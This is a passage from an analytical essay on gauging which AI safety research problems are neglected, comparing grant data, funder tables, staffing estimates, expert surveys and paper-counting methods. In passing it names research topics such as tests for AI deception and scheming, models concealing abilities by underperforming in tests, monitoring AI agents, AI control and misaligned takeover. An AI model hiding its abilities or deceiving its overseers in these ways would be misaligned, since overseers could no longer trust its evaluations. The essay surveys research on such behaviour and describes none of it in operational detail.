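> gap = (papers on the topic ÷ all papers) ÷ (money for the topic ÷ all money)

The gap is a topic's share of papers divided by its share of funding, so a topic with 10% of the papers and 5% of the money has a gap of 2. Replacing $1.04 million with $4.66 million reduces interpretability's gap from 37 to about 8. If none of the grants in the history's $1.04 million are included in the $4.66 million, the total is $5.7 million and the gap is about 7. Interpretability still has a larger share of papers than of funding, but most of the reported gap came from missing grants.

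The gap depends even more on what counts as funding. In 2025 investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, and the history lists this with the other venture capital. Adding all $268.5 million of venture capital would make interpretability's funding about 49 times larger but raise the total for all topics by only about 40%, so the gap would shrink to roughly 1. That would overstate the support for research, since a start-up also spends money on building and selling products. Leaving out the Goodfire investment would understate that support, because papers by Goodfire's staff would count as attention while the money that paid for them would not count as funding.

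The history also finds topics with high funding relative to their number of papers, including governance, agent foundations and scalable oversight. Many policy institutes publish reports on their own websites, and much of the work on agent foundations appears on forums, so counting arXiv papers understates the output of both. The comparison doesn't show that these topics are overfunded.

### Evaluations in 2024, and what came next

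A 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants found that about two thirds of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, largely through one call for proposals. The LessWrong history puts the funder's technical grants that year at about $28 million, so about $19 million would have gone to evaluations and benchmarks.

In the history's breakdown, evaluations received $96.7 million, only $1.5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. About $76 million is for government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. The 2024 analysis and the history both show that evaluations were well funded, but they counted almost entirely different money.

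The government figures also depend on how the author sorted them. The Canadian and Australian institutes are under evaluations, but the British taskforce, which became an institute that tests AI models, is under field-building. Moving the taskforce to evaluations would add about $125 million to that category and more than double its total. But putting an institute's whole budget under evaluations is also wrong, because these bodies do other work. For example, the Canadian institute helps fund the Alignment Project, a British-led programme of alignment research.

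Evaluations received an estimated $19 million in 2024, two thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical grants. That would be only about 11% of the $168 million the organisation committed that year to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding together, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Much of the evaluation funding came from one call for proposals, so a drop the next year could simply mean that the call had ended.

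In 2025 the funder invited proposals on a wider range of subjects. Longterm Wiki describes a technical safety call with about $40 million for 21 research areas. That averages about $1.9 million per area, but nobody has published how the awards were divided, and some areas may have received nothing. Total commitments across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose to $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August.

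Coefficient Giving's largest recent awards suggest that evaluations no longer dominate its funding. In 2026 it approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation doing alignment research, and recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control. The Resolution grant alone is about eight times the estimated 2024 spending on evaluations and benchmarks. Benchmarking still gets part of a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which also collects data and studies the economics of AI. Coefficient Giving hasn't published a breakdown by research problem, so outsiders can't calculate the share that now goes to evaluations.

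Resolution's grant shows how much one classification can matter. Timaeus, an interpretability group, started with $143,000 from Manifund, a platform for funding projects in public, and later merged with Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). If a surveyor classified all of Resolution's grant as interpretability because of Timaeus, adding it to the five grants above would raise the total from less than $5 million to nearly $165 million. If the surveyor classified it as general alignment research, the interpretability total would not change, even if Timaeus's former staff spent part of the grant on interpretability.

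Anyone who tried to repeat the 2024 analysis now would also have incomplete data. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated 1 November) notes that Coefficient Giving's public database omits the Resolution and Redwood grants, as well as $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety. These three awards total at least $240 million, about as much as the $240.6 million the database shows for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2026.

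### Who funds the field now

The bulletin covers 13 funders and gives this year's expected giving for all of them. Many of the figures are estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million |
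| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
| Six smaller funders combined | About $32 million | About $93 million |

The rows for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, and Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of that. Some of this money is counted twice. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and each has its own row. Manifund says such overlaps don't change the overall picture, which is plausible given the size of the largest funder. They matter more for small funders, since that $2.77 million is 39% of what Manifund had distributed by November.

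The expected figures could also change. An earlier edition of the bulletin estimated Longview's 2026 giving at about $350 million by doubling the six-month rise in its published total. The current edition uses $200 million, a figure from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, which includes biological and cyber defence as well as model safety, but it hasn't published a list of recipients.

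The LessWrong history claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its government entries total about $339 million across all years, including multi-year budgets. The history gives no annual total for 2025, but Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in that year alone. The claim therefore doesn't hold for 2025, though it may for 2023.

None of the bulletin's totals shows how much went to each research problem. For SFF's 2025 round, the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum estimates that $29.4 million of $34.2 million went to AI and about $2.6 million to biosecurity, but it doesn't break down the AI money further. In its 2026 round, SFF sorted $63.13 million into tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness, plus an amount it attributes to a combined recommender. These categories don't correspond to research problems either.

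The Alignment Project has the narrowest subject of these programmes. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the first 60 grants, chosen from more than 800 applications, and total support of £27 million. That would average £450,000 per grant, but the true figure is probably lower, because the £27 million is the total available and the institute plans another round.

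The announcement describes the projects by discipline, such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. One grant pays economists to study how incentives and memory affect the control of AI systems, so a table by discipline would list it under economics and not show that it addresses AI control. UK AISI provides a full list of awardees, which a surveyor could use to count grants by problem, but they would need the individual amounts to break down the funding the same way.

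Manifund's *Trace* (2026) is a much larger database, with $3.5 billion in funding and more than 4,900 grants by November. AI assigned most of its cause labels, and Manifund warns that they may be wrong. It also includes estimates for funders that don't report their giving. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, it estimates $47 million in total but itemises only 9%, so about $43 million has no listed recipient from which to infer a research problem.

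| Data | Published breakdown |
|---|---|
| LessWrong history | By research topic, with incomplete grants |
| 2024 analysis of Open Philanthropy | By type of technical research, for one year |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 and 2026 | None by research problem |
| SFF, 2025 | By broad cause |
| Alignment Project | None by research problem, but a list of projects |
| Manifund's bulletin | By funder |
| Manifund's Trace | By cause, mostly with AI labels |

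### Estimating what companies spend

Grant databases leave out the salaries and computing that AI companies pay for themselves. McAleese estimated this spending in his funding overview with a simple formula:

> yearly spending = safety staff × median salary × 2

The factor of 2 covers taxes, benefits, offices, computing and other costs. He based it on the tax returns of two non-profits. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood. For OpenAI, he assumed 5 to 20 safety staff at a median salary of $290,000, or roughly $600,000 each with the other costs. His total for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company, was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

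The inputs are now old. He assumed 10 to 40 safety staff at Anthropic when the company had 164 employees. His table also puts the cost per person there at $600,000, although twice his median salary of $360,000 is $720,000. He thought the total was probably too low, because companies such as OpenAI spend much more on computing than non-profits do.

Newer headcounts change the result considerably. With McAleese's 2025 headcounts for DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and his old costs per person, the formula gives about $45 million a year. With the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four companies, at $600,000 each, it gives about $224 million. Most of the fivefold difference comes from different definitions of safety staff, and neither figure includes increases in salaries or computing costs since 2023.

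The formula could be used to estimate spending on each problem if companies said how many people worked on it. At McAleese's old rate, the 40 Anthropic staff in his 2025 table would cost $24 million a year. He lists them all under interpretability, which is surely too many, but if only a quarter worked on it, Anthropic would be spending about $6 million a year on it. That is more than the five Open Philanthropy grants provide over their full terms.

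## Asking researchers what is neglected

Papers, staff and grants show where effort has gone, but not whether a problem deserves more of it. Researchers can give their opinion on that, describe unpublished work, and admit doubts about where the field is heading. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts about their overall view of the field. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected and concluded that the field was more split than an outsider might think. A paper count wouldn't reveal this split, because researchers can keep publishing on an agenda they have begun to doubt.

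### A ranking of 105 research areas

The most detailed survey of technical priorities is *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, grouped into 20 categories. The team invited 515 people, mostly researchers whose papers it had picked as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them rated at least one area. Respondents chose the categories they knew and gave 546 assessments in total, about five per area.

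For each area, respondents marked their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The statement on importance was that solving the area's core problems, and applying the solutions, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The statement on tractability was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the averages:

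> promise = mean importance × mean tractability

The score can range from 1 to 25. These are the top four and bottom four of the 76 areas that had enough ratings, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
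| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 73 | Protecting models from attacks through their inputs and outputs | 3.00 (4) | 2.67 (3) | 8.00 |
| 74 | Why oversized networks still generalise well | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training algorithms tend to favour | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
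| 76 | The geometry of the errors that training minimises | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical testing and monitoring scored well, and general theory of deep learning scored badly. The exact order means little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered 4 instead of 5, its score would have fallen to 19.83, putting it third. Detecting hidden abilities, such as those a model conceals by underperforming in tests, came sixth with 18.59. That result is much more reliable, because sixteen people rated the area, more than any other, and they agreed closely.

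O'Brien and colleagues also published a list of the 15 most promising areas, which were supposed to average at least 4 on both questions. But on tractability, safety in multi-agent interactions averaged 3.86 and the mechanisms behind language models' reasoning averaged 3.50. Applying the rule to the full results also gives 15 areas, but pluralistic value alignment and an area on transparency and communication protocols replace those two.

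### An older survey and a set of interviews

In early 2024, AE Studio ran an anonymous survey of alignment researchers, which it advertised on the Alignment Forum. For each response, it donated to alignment organisations at a rate of $120 to $240 per hour of the respondent's time. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that about 125 researchers took part. The survey was designed to understand the research community, including its demographics and personality traits, rather than to rank problems. But the researchers generally didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years, which bears on priorities because people who think they have more time have more reason to support slow research. Respondents chose to take part, however, and Alignment Forum readers may not resemble other alignment researchers.

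Interviewers for MxSchons' *The 2025 Peregrine Report* asked 48 experts which interventions would make the most difference over the next two years if money and talent were unlimited. The experts came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government institutes and other organisations, so some probably knew of work that their employers hadn't published. They made 208 proposals in eight domains, from technical alignment to crisis preparation.

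MxSchons was most surprised by the breadth of the answers, and took it as a sign that the field isn't waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. But the question encouraged that result, because someone who thinks the field needs ten years of theory has little to propose for the next two years. Assuming unlimited resources also removes the usual reason for choosing between projects. The proposals are therefore a useful source of ideas, but they don't show which projects most deserve funding.

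### Surveys from 2026

The largest recent expert survey asked about risks rather than research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports this study from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks drawn from an earlier review of 74 risk frameworks. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their ratings.

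On a severity scale from 1 to 5, dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers or states scored highest, both at 3.49. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no further measures against AI risks. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing one. With practical countermeasures, only five stayed above 10%, among them power centralisation and environmental harm.

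These ratings can help a funder judge importance, but a severe risk may need action more than research. Saeri and colleagues asked who was responsible for each risk, and the experts mostly named AI developers and governance bodies.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees whether the community working on such risks should direct more or fewer resources to each problem, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Of the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, and the average rating for that problem was +0.78. The average for misaligned AI takeover was −0.14.

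Several readers objected to how the organisers chose the sample. One pointed out that the summit drew heavily on a single circle of people, and that the reading list included prominent memos arguing for work on AI-enabled seizures of power. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of the list. The survey can't show how much the memos influenced the answers, but the result is better evidence of what this circle thought than of what safety researchers in general think.

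### Important, underfunded, or attractive to work on

Suppose an interpretability researcher thinks the theft of model weights is the most important problem in AI safety. She believes security is already well funded and research on how AI agents collude is the most underfunded. If someone offered her a grant, she would spend it on interpretability, because she is good at it. Asked in a survey for her "top priority", she could give any of these three answers, and pooling her answer with other people's would combine answers to different questions.

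The institute's survey asked about importance directly. Its question on tractability partly indicates which areas are underfunded, since another $10 million should achieve less in an area that already has plenty of funding. But a low rating can also mean that the problem is very hard, or that $10 million is too little to make a difference. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights, averaged 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such areas need longer and larger programmes.

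Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists the ten most important priorities separately from the ten most cost-effective. Shared resources, assessment protocols and incident response are among the most cost-effective, while many of the most important priorities are also among the hardest to carry out. The institute's survey found much the same pattern in security. For example, making confidential computing practical, which is one of the hard priorities on Irregular's list, had a large gap between importance and tractability in the survey.

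Neither tractability nor cost-effectiveness measures how much funding an area already receives. O'Brien and colleagues call testing for dangerous capabilities "undercapitalized relative to its importance", but their survey didn't ask respondents about current funding. They note that five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that a lack of money for top talent was the main obstacle. Evaluations and benchmarks already received most of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024, the year the survey began. An area can receive a large share and still need more, but five comments are weak evidence that this one does, and the respondents might not have known the funding figures.

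Respondents could interpret the wording of the summit survey in more than one way. One thought every problem on the list deserved much more support, and so rated them by how neglected they seemed. A reader suggested that others might have assumed a fixed budget, where more support for one problem means less for another. The −0.14 for misaligned takeover could therefore come from people who consider it the greatest danger but think it already gets its fair share of support. Another respondent gave AI-enabled seizures of power a higher rating partly because politicians and the public might find the threat easier to understand. By that reasoning, a problem that is easy to explain gets a higher rating than an equally neglected one that is hard to explain.

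None of these surveys asked which problems respondents would work on. Fellowships collect that information when people apply, and MATS has compared the research interests of 719 applicants by gender. A funder could use such answers to predict whether a call for proposals would attract applicants. The answers are poor evidence of how important a problem is, since applicants also consider their skills, their careers and which mentors are available.

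### What the questions leave out

A survey that asks people to rate a fixed list of research areas collects no ratings for areas missing from the list. O'Brien and colleagues asked at the end of each category which areas were missing, and respondents suggested 16 new directions. No one rated these, so they aren't in the ranking. In the summit survey, one respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development and would have given it "much more".

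A survey can also include a problem that its rating scale doesn't suit. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate risks to the welfare of AI systems, but their definitions of harm covered people and human institutions. They told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Several experts replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing rather than a judgement of how much the risk mattered, and the researchers left this risk out of their main chart.

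A survey can also lose a problem because too few people rate it. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 of their 105 areas because two or fewer people had rated them on importance or tractability. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. The rule is reasonable because an average of two ratings means very little. But an area that few people study will tend to have few people willing to rate it, so the rule is most likely to remove neglected areas. The team contacted 45 more experts in thinly covered categories, but the gaps remained. The low response rate probably contributed, as about 10% of those invited took part, compared with 51 out of 92 for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey about what AI companies should do.

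Fixed lists have another weakness when respondents can approve of everything. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 ways of reducing risk, and they considered a wide range of them both effective and feasible. That is encouraging, but it doesn't help much in choosing between them. Asking each expert to divide $100 million among the 27 would force a choice.

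Open-ended questions don't limit experts to a fixed list, but they favour whatever comes to mind first. An expert who spent the morning in a meeting about model evaluations is likely to mention them. If nobody in the Peregrine interviews had proposed work on a certain problem, it could mean that all 48 interviewees thought it unimportant, or that none of them thought of it during the interview. Asking them about the problem afterwards would help distinguish these two explanations.

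Experts may also favour their own subject, because they know its merits best or because they would benefit from the funding. The institute's survey was open to this bias because it recruited people who had published in each area and asked them to rate the areas they knew. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the risk but can't measure it, since the answers were anonymous and nobody had to name a specific research area. Some respondents do seem to have shown restraint, as the three people who chose the geometry of training errors as a category they knew gave it an average of 2 for importance.

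Different people rated different categories, and areas rated by a stricter group would score lower, so comparisons within a category are safer. Three people gave the top-ranked area a 5 for importance. Three people, presumably the same ones, gave an average of 2.33 to another area in its category, the theoretical limits of transformers (the usual design for language models).

### What an average hides

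Suppose ten experts rate the importance of two problems.

| Problem | Ten ratings | Average | Ratings of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 | 2.9 | 3 |

Ranking by average puts A first, although nobody feels strongly about it and three people gave B the highest possible rating. Those three may have noticed something the other seven missed, or they may share a pet theory. The average doesn't show which is true, or even that opinions on B were split. Someone searching for neglected problems should ask the three for their reasons, because a serious problem that most of the field doesn't yet recognise would produce ratings like these.

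The institute's survey has a real case. Its respondents disagreed most about verifiable AI architectures, systems whose design allows people to prove that they are safe. This is close to davidad's research programme. Twelve people rated the area, and their answers averaged 3.92 for importance, with a variance of 2.63. Only two sets of twelve whole-number ratings fit those figures:

- eight 5s, three 2s and one 1
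- seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 and two 1s

Either way, at least seven of the twelve gave it the top rating for importance, at least three gave it a 1 or a 2, and nobody was neutral. Opinions on tractability were just as divided, with five ratings of 5 and three of 1. The area's promise score is 13.06, which puts it 45th.

Access control has the same promise score as verifiable architectures. The four raters of access control nearly all gave it a 5 for importance but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. Despite the equal scores, a funder might look for a bigger budget for access control, but ask the two camps on verifiable architectures to explain their views.

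The summit survey's average for misaligned AI takeover, −0.14, also combines opposing views. Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on it, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly towards spending less. The organisers could see this only because they had also asked about timelines. If they had published only the average, it would have looked like mild agreement that enough was already being spent on the problem.

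### Nominating first and rating second

One remedy is to begin with an open question, before respondents see any list. The surveyor then merges duplicates and sends the combined list back to everyone for rating, with separate questions on importance, current funding and willingness to do the work. This lets people rate problems they hadn't thought of themselves. If respondents also name their own field, the surveyor can check whether a problem's high ratings come only from people who work on it.

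The time required is manageable if each person rates only part of the list. Rating all 208 Peregrine proposals on three questions would take one person about an hour and three quarters, at ten seconds for each of the 624 answers. If each of the 48 experts instead rated a random 30, they would need about 15 minutes, and each proposal would get about seven ratings, more than the average area got in the institute's survey.

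The surveyor can address disagreement with a further round, as in the Delphi method. Respondents read the reasons behind the highest and lowest ratings and may then revise their own. This can bring a good argument that only two people knew to everyone's attention. It can also lead those two to give in to the majority, so the surveyor should publish the full spread of ratings from each round as well as the final average.

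Several safety projects have used parts of this design. O'Brien and colleagues let about 15 experts suggest changes to the list before the survey opened, but didn't put the 16 later suggestions to a vote. The Peregrine project began with an open question, and senior participants at a retreat then tested and prioritised the proposals. Saeri and colleagues took risks from an existing review and ran three rounds with feedback. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* went through several rounds of comments. None of these projects appears to have collected open nominations from a broad group of researchers and then had the same group rate them anonymously.

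Even the full design works only for problems that somebody can describe briefly. The researcher in the opening example could nominate the question she spends her Fridays on, whether a model has beliefs. But the other respondents would have to understand it from a sentence or two to rate it, and many would probably choose "I don't know".

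## Problems without an agreed name or measure

To count the papers, staff or grants devoted to a problem, a surveyor needs a name to use as a search term or category. The count can be wrong because the problem has no name, it has several, its name also covers other work, the surveyor files the work under another purpose, or nobody publishes it. A name that also covers other work makes the problem look less neglected than it is, while the other four usually make it look more neglected.

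### Five ways to miscount

Researchers can work on a problem before anyone names it. Wei Dai writes in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that the reasoning in the post had guided his choice of problems "implicitly or intuitively" before he spelled it out in November 2025. He suspected that others had made the argument earlier, perhaps in debates about whether human-feedback training did more good than harm, and he asked readers for sources. Anyone who searched for "illegible problems" in October 2025 would probably have found none of this earlier thinking, and could have concluded that nobody was working on the question.

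A problem can also have several names. Some academics write about "steerability" where AI safety researchers would write about "alignment", so the search for the 2025 shallow review included both terms. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the degree to which a model can be aligned along a particular dimension, such as a user's preferences or a community's norms. A surveyor who searches only for "alignment" will miss papers that use only "steerability", and will overstate how neglected the problem is.

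But the two terms aren't exact synonyms. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) treats steerability as a model's capacity to adopt whichever perspective it is directed towards, and considers this necessary but not sufficient for alignment. A model that adopts any perspective on request would also adopt a dangerous one. A surveyor who merges the terms may therefore make the opposite error and count papers on role play as work on alignment.

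Small differences in wording can split a topic as well. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) tracked topics across 80,814 papers from five AI conferences between 2017 and 2025. Its popularity ranking lists "large language model" first and "large language models" second. Research on AI agents appears under four labels: "agent", "agents", "LLM agents" and "multi-agent system". Each looks like a minor topic, but together they had more than 150 papers in 2025.

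The opposite problem is a name that covers unrelated work. "Alignment" means lining things up in many fields, and the shallow review's team had to remove papers about sequences from its search results. For *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) searched an archive of language-processing research for papers on making AI systems behave in socially desirable ways. They searched 37,260 abstracts for at least two words from a list that included "alignment", "value", "moral" and "feedback", and found 1,089 papers. Software then removed groups of papers on subjects such as medical text and code, and three annotators read the titles and abstracts of the remaining 790. They judged that 497 focused on alignment, so the keyword search alone would have given a count about twice as high.

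Surveyors can also classify alignment work under a topic with another purpose. Alignment isn't among the 20 most popular topics in Khanbayov and Kurban's ranking, but reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, is fourth. The number of papers on reinforcement learning and its subtopics rose from about 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025, and growth sped up in the last two years. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that research on aligning language models and improving their reasoning may have caused this, though they didn't test the idea. If they are right, their data contain much alignment work that a reader looking for an alignment topic would overlook, as with the work on scalable oversight in McAleese's "miscellaneous" category.

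Some safety work looks like ordinary engineering. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped which terms occurred together in the papers they reviewed, and one of the four clusters centred on controlling agents safely, under constraints, in uncertain environments. A researcher who keeps a robot within safe limits may never use the phrase "AI safety". A survey that relies on that phrase would miss her work, even if her methods could help keep other AI agents within limits.

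Some work never appears in public. The 2025 shallow review lists no outputs for Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs, for example, so any count of outputs gives them a zero even though they are active. According to the review's *Methodology*, relying on public information introduces an error of unknown size, and a paper's or researcher's absence from the review isn't strong evidence of irrelevance.

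These errors can cancel out. Suppose researchers write 40 papers on a problem in a year. They keep 10 private and use another name in 10 more, so a search finds 20, along with 20 unrelated papers that contain the term. The total is 40, which is right by accident. The unrelated papers are the easiest error to fix, but if the surveyor removes only those, the count falls to 20 and the problem appears to get half as much research as it does.

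### Counting people without measuring progress

A problem may have a clear name but no agreed way to measure progress on it. Someone surveying the field can then count the people who say they work on the problem, but can't tell whether their work is relevant to it.

Existing measures of steerability cover only part of the problem. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) criticises tests that score a model on one dimension at a time, because they miss side effects. For example, a model asked to make a text easier to read might also remove half of its content and still get full marks for readability. The paper's own test measures several dimensions at once, but only for attributes that are easy to verify, and leaves goals such as style for later. If most researchers made the same choice, an accurate count of steerability researchers could include hardly anyone working on goals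 that are hard to verify.

Many papers don't clearly state their goal. Dönmez and Falenska selected 281 papers on the social side of alignment and had annotators label the goal each one set for the system. The most common label was "underspecified", for abstracts that didn't clearly state a goal. The annotators worked from titles and abstracts, so the full papers may be clearer, but most paper counts also rely on titles and abstracts.

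Published results may also be wrong. In a pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), one coder checked ten alignment papers and found that none had independent verification. With only ten papers, the statistical upper limit for the true share is 27.8%, so verification could be absent or moderately common. But if it is as rare as the pilot suggests, a count of papers includes many findings that nobody else has confirmed.

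The lack of a measure may also discourage work on a problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which five AI agents work on the same alignment failure in parallel. Each agent repeatedly proposes a method, trains a model and posts its score to a shared leaderboard, for up to 48 hours or until scores stop improving. The system can't start without a benchmark to improve on. If such systems become common, problems with benchmarks could get a great deal of automated work, while automated work on other problems couldn't begin until somebody worked out what to measure.

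### Four ways to find hidden work

When a problem has no agreed name, a surveyor can start from a text about it and look for others that cite it. One copy of Dai's post lists 28 links to it, 10 from posts and 18 from comments. Two of the posts are listed twice, so there are eight distinct posts. Only one of them, Dai's own follow-up, has a form of the word "legible" in its title, so a title search for that word would miss the other seven.

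However, a link to Dai's post doesn't show that someone worked on the problem. The eight posts include one writer's selection of top posts and a self-study journal. Links to Dai's post also can't lead to older work, so the surveyor would have to look for that through the post's own references, which Dai was still asking readers to supply.

Another remedy is to use software to group papers by similarity of text, which can bring together papers on the same subject even if they use different names for it. Kirchner and colleagues tried a data-driven survey of alignment research in 2022 and, according to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), found five clusters: agent alignment, tool alignment, theory, governance, and human values. Interpretability and scalable oversight both fall under tool alignment, so the clusters are too broad to show which of the two has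 too few researchers.

The 2025 shallow review also tried automatic clustering and judged that it "wasn't very good". The review gives no score or examples with this verdict, so it's hard to tell whether the papers were unsuitable or a different technique would have worked. Its team is considering more specialised techniques.

Clustering worked better in *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of 692 papers on AI bias. Software grouped the papers into four clusters, which the researchers compared with five subject areas they had assigned by hand. The two groupings scored 0.53 on the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when groupings match no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. The match was closest for health and recommender systems, each of which overlapped with a single cluster by more than 85%.

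The researchers set the software to form clusters of at least 20 papers. If a problem had only 12 papers, the software would have grouped them with a larger subject or left them with the eight papers that fitted no cluster. Lowering the minimum would allow smaller clusters, but more of them would be accidental. Clustering is therefore better at dividing up a subject with many papers than at finding one with very few.

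Automatic clustering can still help a surveyor decide what to read. Dönmez and Falenska compared automatic clusters with their annotators' labels and found that disagreements often involved papers with unclear or ambiguous terms. Reading those papers first is a low-effort way to look for work that goes by an unexpected name.

A surveyor can also have several people classify the same papers and report how often they agree. For a rare problem, the plain percentage is misleading. Suppose two coders read 100 papers and each marks five as being about the problem, but only two papers are marked by both. They agree on those two and on the 92 that neither marked, so their agreement is 94%. If each had picked five papers at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a common agreement score, corrects for this:

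> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low score is a useful warning that the number of papers on the problem depends on how they are counted. It is two if both coders have to agree, or eight if one is enough.

However, high agreement doesn't show that the categories are good. If the categories omit a problem, two careful coders can agree on every paper and still record no work on it. Dönmez and Falenska reduced this risk by letting their annotators write their own labels, and later merged the resulting 25 labels into broader groups.

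Of these methods, only interviews can find work that has no paper and no name. The interviewer can describe the problem in several ways, then ask who has tried to solve it and why they stopped. This would reach a researcher who spends her Fridays studying whether models have beliefs, but only if the interviewer knew to contact her. Interviewers usually find people through publications and personal contacts, so they can miss the same obscure researchers that the other methods miss.

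### How early a topic shows up

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether publication data can reveal a topic before it becomes popular. Their rule flags a keyword that meets four conditions:

- it first reached three papers a year within the previous three years
- its number of papers grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years
- it appeared at three or more of the five conferences
- it had between 5 and 300 papers that year

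They chose these thresholds using data up to 2021 and applied the rule to the 223 topics with at least 10 papers in 2022. Then they checked which topics had reached at least three times their 2022 level by 2025. Of the 71 topics the rule flagged, 19 tripled and 52 did not, a precision of 27%. The rule caught 63% of the 30 topics that tripled. Choosing topics at random would have given a precision of 13.5%, half the rule's precision.

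Tripling can also partly reflect the field's overall growth, although Khanbayov and Kurban say that a relative threshold avoids this dependence. The five conferences published 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a topic could triple while its share of all papers rose by only about a third.

In the five past cases Khanbayov and Kurban examined, including diffusion models and large language models, the surge came one to three years after the topic first appeared at scale, or about two years on average. Two years' notice could help a funder, but the rule works only after researchers have settled on a keyword and several have published papers under it. AI control, with two papers in six years by Silva's count, would fall far short of five a year. Khanbayov and Kurban also left out workshops, where new topics may appear first.

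Their results for interpretability depended heavily on the choice of keyword. The number of interpretability papers more than quadrupled after 2022, but the rule did not detect this growth because researchers had used the keyword since before 2020, so it no longer counted as new. The newer phrase "mechanistic interpretability" met the conditions in 2025, when it appeared in 100 papers. A surveyor using this rule could easily mistake a new phrase for a new problem, or overlook new work that researchers describe with an established term.

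Khanbayov and Kurban plan to add topic modelling, which looks for words that tend to occur together and doesn't need a keyword in advance. It could find a subject before researchers agree on its name, but only if they are already publishing on it. Both methods also look for topics that are about to grow, so they could miss a neglected problem that gets three papers a year for a decade.

### Estimating what two lists miss

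Comparing two surveys of the same field can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Suppose one lists 60 research agendas, the other lists 50, and 40 appear in both. Together they list 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different agendas. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can then estimate the total number of agendas in the field, including those missing from both surveys.

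The first list contains 40 of the 50 agendas on the second, or 80%. If the second list is a fair sample of the field, the first list should contain about 80% of all agendas. Its 60 agendas would then be 80% of the total:
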